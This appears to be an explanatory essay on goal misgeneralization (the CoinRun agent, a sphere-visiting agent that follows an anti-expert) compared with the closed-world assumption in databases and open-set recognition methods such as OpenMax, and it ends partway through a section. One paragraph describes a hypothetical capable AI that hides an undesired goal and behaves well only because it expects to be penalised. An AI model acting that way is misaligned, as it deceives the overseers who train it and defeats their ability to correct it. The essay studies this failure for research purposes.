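# Goal misgeneralization as a failure of the closed-world assumption

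## Goal misgeneralization, the closed-world assumption and open-set recognition

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to touch a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the game from screen pixels. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ran past it and continued to the right-hand end.

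### What happened in CoinRun

These agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the current image of the game and outputs a move. The reward is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else.

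The designers want the agent to get the coin, and that reward correctly measures this intended goal. "Go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. As long as the coin sits at the right-hand end, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the end earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for selecting one over the other. When the coin is moved, the two policies behave differently. Such a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called a distribution shift. This one was modest, because every object in the test levels was familiar and only the coin's position was new.

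The agents had plenty of practice, training for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels generated by a program. The variety in ledges and enemies is probably why their skill at running and jumping carried over so well. But the agents couldn't learn from these levels whether the coin or its location mattered, because the coin was always in the same place.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Both are easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. Even when both are met, an agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect these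 biases to favour proxies fairly often, because a proxy may rest on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Saying that the CoinRun agent pursues the goal "go right" therefore describes how it plays.

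### Lost competence, wrong goals and wrong rewards

An agent that scores badly in a new setting may have lost its capabilities rather than misgeneralized its goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with several outcomes in the same simulated world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

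When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, which is what people usually mean when they say a system broke on unfamiliar data. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered through the obstacles as well as ever and followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next. They wanted the agent to follow at first, notice the negative reward, which was among its observations, and then start exploring for itself. The agent's competence made the result worse, because its score went well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

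Can one draw this line formally? Langosco and colleagues try, by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. One explanation is that the path came from something aiming at a goal. The other is that it came from a fixed rule for reacting to observations, which they call a device. Write τ for the path, *R* for a possible reward function, *d* for a possible device, and η for the weight that each candidate receives in advance. Then the two explanations assign the path these probabilities:

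$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The inequality means that a goal of some kind explains the policy's behavior better than a fixed rule does.

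Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted walks across a small grid. One walker took the shortest path to the target's old location, ignoring its new one. With a prior of 0.5, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that this walker was goal-directed. Another walker had memorised a single route and moved at random whenever it started elsewhere, and the formula gave it a probability of about 0.07. Both results are right, but these are easy cases. The method requires a sensible, weighted list of possible goals, and the researchers concede that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

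Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the *intended* goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. If a small amount of retraining could not get the CoinRun agent to reach a coin halfway along a level, they would call it a capability failure. They describe their account of capability as provisional, which seems fair, since it depends on how much tuning counts as "a little". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization relative to a training objective and a set of training distributions, and still requires both robust capability on the new distributions and pursuit of the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same definition and treats the failure as one case of the broader problem of predicting, from how developers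 trained an agent, what it will do in environments it has never seen.

Reward misspecification is a different problem, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

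Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score. An agent with a misspecified reward does something unwanted and scores highly, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin and collects nothing. The CoinRun reward has no bug to fix. Training with the same reward on levels where the coin's position varied would have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

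The stakes are low with a game character. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) consider the same ambiguity in a far more capable system. They imagine two such systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal, but behaves well for the time being because it has worked out that its designers would penalise it for acting on that goal. The two behave identically throughout training, so rewarding good behaviour could produce either one.

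### The closed-world assumption in databases

The idea of a closed world comes from a much drier part of computer science. A database lists facts, and somebody has to decide what to conclude when a fact is missing. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, takes the case of an airline. The database lists every flight and the cities that it connects. If there is no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, then a person who consults the database will conclude that it doesn't. (Reiter worked in Vancouver and presented the paper in Toulouse, so the question may not have been idle.)

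This inference is so natural that its assumptions are easy to miss. Reiter illustrates this with a table of four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. In the table, *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. The obvious answer to who does not teach *B* is *c* and *d*, but this doesn't follow by ordinary logic, because nothing in the table states that either of them does not teach *B*. Logically, whether they do is unknown.

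Reiter calls this strict reading the open-world assumption. Under it, only what follows from the recorded facts counts as established, and everything else stays open. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever one cannot derive counts as false. Formally, one takes the database *DB*, collects the negation of every basic fact that *DB* does not prove, and answers questions from the two together:

$$DB \;\cup\; \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

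Here *P* is a relation such as "teaches" and *c* stands for the particular things that it relates.

The closed-world assumption saves space by letting us leave out negative facts. In the school, eight of the twelve possible pairs of teacher and student are negative. In an airline's network, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, and nobody wants to write down every route that flight 103 does not fly. Leaving them out requires an assumption that Reiter states as "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school were unsure whether *a* teaches *C*, it could not leave the pair out, since anyone reading the table would take the omission as a no. Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications. It is warranted for a timetable because the airline decides where its planes go, so a flight missing from a complete timetable doesn't exist.

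The closed-world assumption breaks down when the database contains an unresolved alternative. Suppose it records that a person is in one of two cities, but not which one. We cannot derive that the person is in the first city, so the closed-world rule adds that they are not there. For the same reason, it adds that they are not in the second city, and the database now contradicts itself. Reiter proves that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which, roughly speaking, cannot express an either/or between positive facts. The open-world reading avoids the contradiction because it adds nothing to the original record and leaves open which city the person is in.

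### From missing facts to missing classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. A typical image classifier computes a score for each class on its list, say dog, frog and bird, and outputs the class with the highest score. For classifiers, the closed-world assumption is that every input belongs to a class seen in training. Both this assumption and Reiter's version treat what is known as complete. Under Reiter's version, we conclude that a flight missing from the timetable doesn't exist. A classifier in effect treats a class missing from its list as nonexistent too, but it still has to assign the input to some class, so it labels a photograph of a raccoon as a dog, a frog or a bird.

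The phrase had reached computer vision by 2013. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, contrasted systems that make "closed world assumptions" with systems that can encounter something new. Its example is a dog recognizer trained with pictures of frogs and birds as counterexamples, then shown an owl and a raccoon. A standard linear classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of image features and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set. The raccoon falls on the dog side because no training example led the classifier to set a limit there. Denzler's slides, *Open Set Recognition*, cite this work as the most recent in the field and carry the heading "From closed world assumption to open set recognition".

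*Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016) then applied the phrase to text. Its example is a social scientist who uses a classifier to collect posts on a few topics from a website that covers many. Most posts will belong to none of the chosen topics, but a conventional classifier with *m* classes has to assign each post to one of them. Fei and Liu call for a classifier with *m* + 1 possible answers, including "unknown".

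Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent from training. It requires a reject option, an output that declines to choose a known class. Well before 2013, researchers had studied classifiers that reject an input when its best score is low. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that such classifiers still operate under the closed-set assumption. Rejecting low scores is meant to avoid choosing the wrong known class when an input might be a dog or a frog. A raccoon is neither, but a classifier may still give "dog" a high score. Scheirer and colleagues therefore propose limiting how far from the training data a known label may extend, by keeping what they call open-space risk small.

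Geng and colleagues sort the classes a classifier might encounter into four categories, based on what the training data contained about them. The category names are adapted from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. The animals below are examples for a dog recognizer.

| Kind of class | What training contained | Image example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class | Dogs, with photographs labelled "dog" |
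| Known unknown | Examples used only as negatives | Frogs and birds, labelled "not dog" |
| Unknown known | No examples, but some description | Zebras, described as striped horses but never pictured |
| Unknown unknown | Nothing at all | Raccoons |

Geng and colleagues added the unknown known category, which mostly matters to researchers who want a system to recognise a class from a description alone. Open-set recognition is about the unknown unknown. Adding more counterexamples doesn't solve this problem. A developer who thinks of raccoons can photograph some and turn them into a known unknown, but nobody can do this for every kind of thing that might appear in front of a camera.

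Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection deal with much the same problem as open-set recognition. Anomaly detection separates normal inputs from abnormal ones without having to classify the normal ones, and its training data may contain a few unlabelled anomalies. Out-of-distribution detection, when applied to classifiers, is nearly the same task as open-set recognition, but it covers a wider range of problems, and its researchers often take their unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that people use the names interchangeably even though the fields have developed independently and borrowed little from one another.

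### A familiar goal and a familiar label

Research on goal misgeneralization developed separately from open-set recognition. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the concern to 2016, among people worried about advanced AI. They classify the phenomenon as a failure of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning a failure to perform well on data unlike the training data. Open-set recognition grew out of computer vision, with applications such as checking a face against a claimed identity when anyone might be an impostor. A system succeeds at this task when it recognises that an input is unlike the training data and declines to label it. Langosco and colleagues' paper cites no work on open-set recognition. The two fields have had some contact since, as Bengio and colleagues list anomaly monitoring, alongside more varied training, among the promising directions for research on misalignment.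 But no published paper seems to have applied open-space risk to goal misgeneralization, and any parallel between the two fields is for now an analogy that needs checking.

An agent that pursues a familiar goal in a new situation resembles a closed-set classifier that gives a familiar label to a new kind of object. A classifier with three classes has to answer "dog", "frog" or "bird" for any photograph. The CoinRun policy has to output a move at every step, and none of its moves signals that a level is unfamiliar. When the coin is somewhere new, the policy outputs the sort of moves that earned reward in training. In both cases, the designers treated the training situations as if they covered everything that mattered.

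The resemblance is weaker than it first appears. A raccoon belongs to a class that was absent from training, but nothing in the test levels does, including the moved coin. The moved coin is a novel arrangement, meaning familiar objects in a combination or position absent from training. Scheirer and colleagues mention unknown "combinations, and configurations" alongside unknown objects when they motivate their work, so the broad idea may cover novel arrangements. But their formal definition is about unknown classes, and it isn't obvious what the unknown class would be in a level where the coin has moved a few steps to the left.

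CoinRun's training levels also left the goal ambiguous from the start. Success in them fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", much as Reiter's database could place a person in either of two cities. The dog recognizer's training labels, by contrast, establish that the photographs show dogs, and its problem begins when a photograph shows something else. An open-world reading of the CoinRun record would keep both goals as possibilities, but when the coin moves, the trained policy acts on one of them. A reject option might usefully stop the agent at that point, but it would not reveal which goal the designers intended.

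Whether an alarm for unfamiliar situations could help depends on why the agent runs right. The new level may lie beyond anything that training constrained, much as the raccoon lies beyond the dogs, in which case the alarm would go off at about the right time. But the policy may instead have learned to ignore the coin, so that the network processes a level with a moved coin much as it processes any other. An alarm that relies on the network's own processing could then easily fail to go off. The sphere-visiting agent suggests a further complication, because its observations included the penalties for following the anti-expert all along. An alarm could have used those penalties, but the policy kept following the anti-expert despite them.

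## How open-set recognition measures and limits the risk of the unknown

Scheirer and colleagues want to keep open-space risk small. For a dog recognizer, this risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. Because the risk depends on geometry, a training procedure can minimise it without any examples of unknown things.

### Openness

Some recognition problems are more open than others, and Scheirer and colleagues begin by putting a number on this. Their measure, openness, compares the number of classes available in training with the number that turn up in testing and the number that the system has to identify, which they call target classes:

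$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}|+|\text{target classes}|}}$$

Suppose a system trains on 10 classes, has to identify those same 10, and is tested on 30. The fraction is 20/40, and its square root is about 0.71, so the openness is 1 − 0.71, or about 29%. If testing included only the original 10 classes, the openness would be zero and the problem would be closed. With 1,000 testing classes, it would be 86%. The square root makes openness rise more slowly as classes are added. Without it, 30 testing classes would give an openness of 50%.

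Geng and colleagues noticed that the formula can give a meaningless negative value when a system trains on more classes than it has to identify. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, the openness is about −5%. They replace the target classes in the denominator with the training classes, which gives 11% here and leaves the 29% of the earlier example unchanged.

Openness is a crude measure even after this repair. Twenty kinds of wolf and fox add as much to it as twenty kinds of truck, although a dog recognizer should find the trucks far easier to reject. Openness also depends on how many classes will turn up, which nobody knows outside an experiment. Researchers get around this by holding some classes out of training and treating them as unknown, so published tests only cover "unknown" classes that somebody thought of.

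### Open-space risk

The ideal classifier has the lowest expected error over every input it will ever receive. Calculating that error requires the joint probability distribution of inputs and classes, which nobody knows, so the usual substitute is the error on the training data, or empirical risk. Scheirer and colleagues point out that we also know where the positive examples are, and that far from them we have no good basis for assigning the positive label.

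They call the space far from known data open space. With no reason to prefer one label there, the principle of indifference suggests treating all labels as equally likely. But nobody can spread equal probability over an infinite space, because the total has to be 1. So they take a large ball $S_o$ that holds the training examples and the open space $\mathcal{O}$ around them, and compare volumes inside it:

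$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. The denominator is the volume of everything labelled positive, and the numerator is the part of that volume in open space. Scheirer and colleagues offer this as one of several possible definitions, and they do not specify how far from the known examples open space begins. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, set this distance by drawing a small ball of radius *r* around each known example and counting everything outside these balls as open.

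In a one-dimensional example, each input is a single number, the positive examples fill the interval from 0 to 1, and *r* is 1, so everything from −1 to 2 counts as near. The large ball is the interval from −10 to 10. A classifier with a single boundary at 0 labels everything from 0 to 10 positive. Of that length of 10, the 8 units from 2 to 10 are open, so the open-space risk is 0.8. Adding a second boundary at 3 shrinks the positive region to a length of 3, of which only the last unit is open, and the risk drops to one third.

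If we widen the ball to run from −100 to 100, the classifier with two boundaries still has a risk of one third. The classifier with a single boundary now labels everything from 0 to 100 positive. Its risk rises to 0.98, and it approaches 1 as we widen the ball further.

The figures also depend on *r*, which is a matter of judgement. If *r* were 2, the second boundary at 3 would remove the risk.

Minimising open-space risk alone would be a mistake. A classifier that accepted only exact copies of its training pictures would have none, and it would reject every new dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimises a sum, the open-set risk:

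$$\arg\min_{f}\;\{\,R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)\,\}$$

$R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the empirical risk on the positive examples and known negatives, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. The preferred choice for $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the inverse of the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of "dog" answers that are right) with recall (the share of dogs found), because plain accuracy is misleading when nearly everything is a negative. A classifier that finds only 1 dog out of 100 but correctly rejects 100,000 other things is still 99.9% accurate.

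### From a half-space to a slab

A standard linear classifier produces a single boundary like the one in the example. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice when Scheirer and colleagues were writing, places a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the training examples on either side. This boundary separates dogs from frogs, but the dog region has no limit on the side away from the frogs, where the raccoon falls.

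Open-space risk grows with the number of features. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius $r_y$ inside a larger ball of radius $r_o$, and the space between the two counts as open. For a flat boundary, the open-space risk is roughly $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and an outer ball twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is about 0.999. One of the sets that Scheirer and colleagues used contained 3,780 image features.

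Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that only the slab between the two gets the positive label. The algorithm trains an ordinary linear SVM and computes a score for every training example. It leaves one plane at the SVM's boundary and places the other at the highest-scoring positive example. It then moves the two planes back and forth over the sorted scores, looking for the lowest open-set risk. For this search it uses a simpler stand-in for the ratio of volumes. If *w* is the width of the slab and $\delta^{+}$ the width needed to hold all the positive examples, the main part of the penalty is

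$$\frac{w}{\delta^{+}}+\frac{\delta^{+}}{w}$$

The left-hand term grows when the slab is too wide and the right-hand term grows when it is too narrow, so their sum is lowest when the slab just fits the data. In the one-dimensional example, the penalty is about 3.3 for the slab from 0 to 3, 2 (the minimum) for a slab from 0 to 1, and infinite for a classifier with no second boundary. Two further terms let the user give extra weight to the space right next to each plane.

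In a plane, a slab is a strip between two parallel lines that extends forever in both directions, a weakness that doesn't appear in one dimension. Suppose the same examples lie along a short segment of the plane and the world is a disc of radius 10. The strip from 0 to 3 covers an area of about 59 within the disc, of which less than 4 is within 1 of an example. Its open-space risk is 0.94, only slightly better than the half-plane's 0.98.

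Scheirer and colleagues' formula divides by the region labelled positive, so a slab's risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. They argue that the risk vanishes because the slab takes up a shrinking share of the whole ball. Its share does shrink, but their formula doesn't measure that. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) raises a similar objection, that the slab still occupies infinite space.

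The second plane reduces the wrongly labelled area in the disc from about 154 to about 56, and this helps in practice. Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from one collection and tested them on classes from another, most of which were absent from training. The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison. But as openness rose from 42% to 82%, performance still fell for both the 1-vs-set machines and the standard ones.

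### Scores that fall with distance

A classifier can bound the known region on every side by using a score that falls in every direction away from the known data. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, a follow-up to the 2013 work, introduced the compact abating probability, an estimate of class membership that decreases as a point moves from known data toward open space. If the classifier rejects every point that scores below some threshold, it accepts only a finite region around the examples.

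Many SVMs compare a new input with stored training examples through a radial kernel, a similarity that shrinks towards zero with distance. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities plus a constant *b*, so far from all the examples it approaches *b*. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the region labelled positive is bounded if and only if *b* is negative. If *b* is positive, any input far enough from the training examples is labelled positive. Their method adds a term to the training objective that pushes *b* below zero. They suggest that standard training often produces a negative *b* without aiming for it, because when one class is trained against all the others, the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones.

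Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, attach a falling probability to individual training examples. For an example $x_i$ and a new input $x'$, the probability that the input belongs with the example is

$$\Psi(x_i,x')=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i-x'\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

The scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ come from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use to model the smallest or largest values in a sample. Rudd and colleagues fit it to half the distance from $x_i$ to each of the nearest examples of other classes, which is roughly where the boundary between classes would be. If both parameters are 2, an input at distance 1 scores 0.78 and one at distance 4 scores 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels inputs beyond a distance of about 1.7 as "unknown".

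The positions of the known classes therefore determine how far each label extends. If the nearest frog is 20 units from the dogs, the half-distances are around 10, and a raccoon 7 units away will still be labeled a dog. Geng and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, because relying on the layout of known classes is risky when unknown classes are laid out differently.

Rejection thresholds are also hard to set. The follow-up work combined two SVMs with Weibull curves and recommended a threshold of half the problem's openness, or about 0.15 for the problem with 30 testing classes. But openness is usually unknown, as Geng and colleagues object, so using this threshold requires knowing how many classes have not yet been encountered.

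### OpenMax

These methods took image features as given. Deep networks learn their own features and usually end in a step called softmax, which turns raw class scores into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. This builds in the closed-world assumption, because those probabilities still add up to 1 when the image shows a raccoon, which belongs to none of the known classes.

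Bendale and Boult found in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that rejecting inputs whose highest class probability is low helps only somewhat. This method fails most clearly on "fooling" images, which other researchers had made so that a network classifies them with near certainty even though a person sees nothing in particular in them.

Their replacement, OpenMax, looks at the whole pattern of scores just before softmax, which they call the activation vector. A picture of a hammerhead shark raises the hammerhead score, but it also raises the scores of great white sharks and other large fish, and leaves baseballs alone. A fooling image may push up the hammerhead score without the rest of the pattern. OpenMax works on a network that has already been trained, as follows:

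1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. This gives one mean vector per class.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class's mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in the main experiments). The fit describes how far out a genuine member of the class can be expected to lie.
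3. For a new input, take the α highest-scoring classes, usually ten. For each, use the fitted distribution to turn the input's distance *d* from the class mean into a probability *W*(*d*) that it is an outlier.
4. Reduce the score of each of these classes according to that probability. The class ranked *i* keeps the fraction $\omega_i = 1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}W(d)$ of its score, so the top-ranked classes can lose the most.
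5. Add up everything the classes lost and make it the score of a new output, "unknown". Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the winning probability is too low.

(The printed algorithm has the complement of *W* in step 4, which would penalise inputs for being close to the mean. The accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.)

Suppose a network gives a raccoon scores of 6 for dog, 2 for frog and 1 for bird. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.98 for dog. Now suppose the raccoon's activation vector is so far from the dog mean that *W* is 0.95. With α at 10, the dog score is multiplied by 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145, and falls from 6 to 0.87. The 5.13 it loses becomes the score for "unknown". If we keep the frog and bird scores unchanged for simplicity, "unknown" now has a probability of 0.93 and dog about 0.01. For a real dog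 close to the mean, with *W* at 0.05, the same calculation gives dog a probability of 0.96.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a standard image network of the time, using 50,000 pictures from its 1,000 known classes, 15,000 pictures from 360 classes it had never seen, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network, a useful but not enormous gain on 80,000 images. A 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation vectors did much worse, with an F-measure of 0.407 compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

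OpenMax was good at rejecting fooling images but much weaker at rejecting unknown classes that resemble known ones. The activation vector for a shark of an unfamiliar species, for example, may be too close to a familiar species' mean to be rejected. Geng and colleagues also report the criticism that nothing in ordinary training makes the network cluster each class's examples around their mean, even though OpenMax relies on distance from that mean.

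### Learning the rejected classes

Rejecting a raccoon leaves the question of what to do with it. In open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult defined in their 2014 paper, a system labels the rejected inputs and learns them as new classes. Their formal definition has three parts:

- a recognition function for several classes at once, each with limited open-space risk, and a novelty detector that decides when none of them applies
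- a labelling process that assigns the rejected inputs to new classes
- an incremental learning step that adds those classes without retraining the whole system

Raccoons would thus start as unknown unknowns and end up on the list. Ideally the whole process would be automatic, but Bendale and Boult leave the labelling to people.

The Nearest Non-Outlier system represents each class by the mean of its examples, after a learned linear transformation of the features. A class's score is highest at its mean and falls steadily to zero at a distance τ. The system labels an input unknown if every class scores zero. It learns a new class by adding the mean of the newly labelled examples to its list, which takes almost no time. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, it did almost 74% better than the same kind of classifier without a reject option.

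Rudd and colleagues object that this method considers only the distance to a class mean and ignores how the examples are distributed. Their Extreme Value Machine is meant to do the same job with better-grounded boundaries. Later, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues in Boult's laboratory tried to do without the human labeller in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020). They grouped similar rejected inputs and treated each good enough group as a class. Such a system can detect that it keeps meeting the same unfamiliar kind of animal, but it can't tell that the animal is a raccoon or whether the system's owner would want it handled like a dog.

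### What a bound on open-space risk proves

Suppose a classifier uses a non-negative weighted sum of scores, each of which falls with distance from the training data in the required way. Bendale and Boult proved in 2014 that for any level of open-space risk, including zero, some threshold keeps the classifier at or below that level. This holds because each score, cut off high enough, labels only a bounded region with no open space in it, and a finite number of such regions put together is still bounded. Papers in this field often claim "bounded open-space risk" for their methods, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a classifier makes no mistakes.

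The theorem guarantees that known labels can stay close to known data, but not that unknown inputs will fall elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier labels a raccoon as a dog if its features fall at 0.5, even at zero open-space risk. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier at the zero-risk threshold may generalise little or not at all, since it may reject new dogs along with everything else. They also warn that adding a reject option isn't enough to guarantee limited open-space risk. For example, an SVM that rejects inputs close to its boundary can still label inputs far beyond the known dogs as dogs.

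The limit on risk depends on the space in which one measures distance and on the measure used. The proof for OpenMax bounds the risk in the space of activation vectors, which Bendale and Boult chose deliberately. An adversarial image, altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify it, lies very close to a training image in pixels but may be far from its assigned class in activations. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so two points can be very far apart and still count as close if they lie in the same direction. Cosine distance alone therefore doesn't give a bounded region, and Bendale and Boult's main experiments combined it with straight-line distance.

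The choice of space can also make the guarantee worthless. Suppose a network reduces the input *x* of the one-dimensional example to a feature that equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. A raccoon at 8 then has the same feature as a dog at 1, so no threshold on the feature can separate them. A classifier that accepts features from 0 to 1 has no open-space risk in feature space, but it accepts every input from 0 to 10, and its risk over the inputs is still the original 0.8.

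Bendale and Boult prove that limiting the risk after a linear transformation of the features also limits it before the transformation. But their premise is hard to satisfy when the transformation discards dimensions. It treats a transformed value as open if any input far from the training examples can produce it, and once a dimension is gone, such inputs can produce the same values as the training examples. They acknowledge that a small risk in the reduced space may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

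Jafarzadeh and colleagues, whose laboratory helped to invent open-space risk, in effect abandon its guarantee for deep networks. They prove that if a network's inputs and activation functions are bounded, its features always fall inside some finite box. Any classifier then has bounded open-space risk if it labels everything outside the box unknown. But no real input ever produces features outside the box, so this reject option would never be used. They therefore take the bound for granted, and note that overlap between the features of known and unknown things is at least as big a problem as features that lie far away. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) had already judged the existing techniques "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", especially in deep networks.

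More recent papers state their assumptions more explicitly. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) assumes that the scores of inputs from a known class cluster around their average, makes a separate assumption about the features of unknown inputs, and does not claim that its training method alone guarantees the clustering. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) estimates the risk of each decision instead of using volumes. It covers the risks that the system accepted an unknown, confused two known identities or rejected a known one, and also accounts for inputs too degraded to support a specific answer. Four weights, tuned on validation data, combine these components into one score. This score is closer to what a user wants to know, but the quality of the weights is limited by the unknowns in the validation data.

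The original formalism is also inconsistent about novel arrangements. Scheirer and colleagues had unknown combinations in mind, but their definition of an open-set problem requires openness above zero, and only unknown classes raise openness. A photograph of a dog with a frog on its head contains two known classes and adds nothing to openness, so a collection of such photographs would count as a closed problem. The formula for open-space risk has no such restriction, because it uses only distances and regions. The photograph is in open space if its features lie far from those of every training picture, but not if the network has learned features that represent the dog and leave out what is on its head.

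## What open-space risk would mean for a policy

The definitions below of open-space risk for a policy are new, and nobody has tested them on a trained agent. They are worth attempting because they show which parts of goal misgeneralization open-space risk can be applied to.

The most direct translation replaces images with situations. Let $f(s)$ be 1 wherever the policy acts as usual in situation *s*, and 0 wherever it stops or asks for help. If $S_o$ contains all the situations under consideration and $\mathcal{O}$ contains those far from anything in training, the formula keeps the shape it had for classifiers:

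$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(\pi)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(s)\,ds}{\int_{S_o} f(s)\,ds}$$

The CoinRun policy can't stop or ask, so $f(s)$ is always 1 and the risk is the fraction of situations that lie far from training. That fraction is the same for every policy that always acts. An agent that fetches the coin wherever it is has the same risk as one that runs past it, so this version of open-space risk can't measure goal misgeneralization.

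The formula covers only one way an agent can be closed. An agent can also be closed in its perception, if unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features, or in its goal, if it applies one interpretation of the reward in every situation. The terms of open-set recognition mean something different in each case.

| Where the agent is closed | What plays the part of a class | Open space | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
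| Actions | A move, such as "right" | Situations far from all training situations | Stopping or asking for help |
| Perception | A familiar pattern of features inside the network | Unfamiliar inputs, including those that produce a familiar pattern | An alarm for unfamiliar inputs |
| Goal | One reading of the reward, such as "reach the end" | Situations where the readings that fit training call for different moves | Asking which reading is right |

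### Closed actions

According to the survey *Managing the unknown* (2023), an ordinary classifier divides the whole feature space among its known classes. A policy with no option to stop similarly divides all situations among its moves.

This explains why the CoinRun agent never declines to act, and why it repeats a familiar response however far it gets from where that response earned reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. A linear dog recognizer similarly labels every input on one side of its boundary a dog, however far that input is from the dogs it was trained on.

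But moving right may well be correct in a level unlike any in training, whereas labelling a raccoon "dog" is always an error. The agent was trained on 100,000 levels so that it could handle new ones. A strict limit on distance from the training data would make it stop in many levels that it could have finished.

### Closed perception

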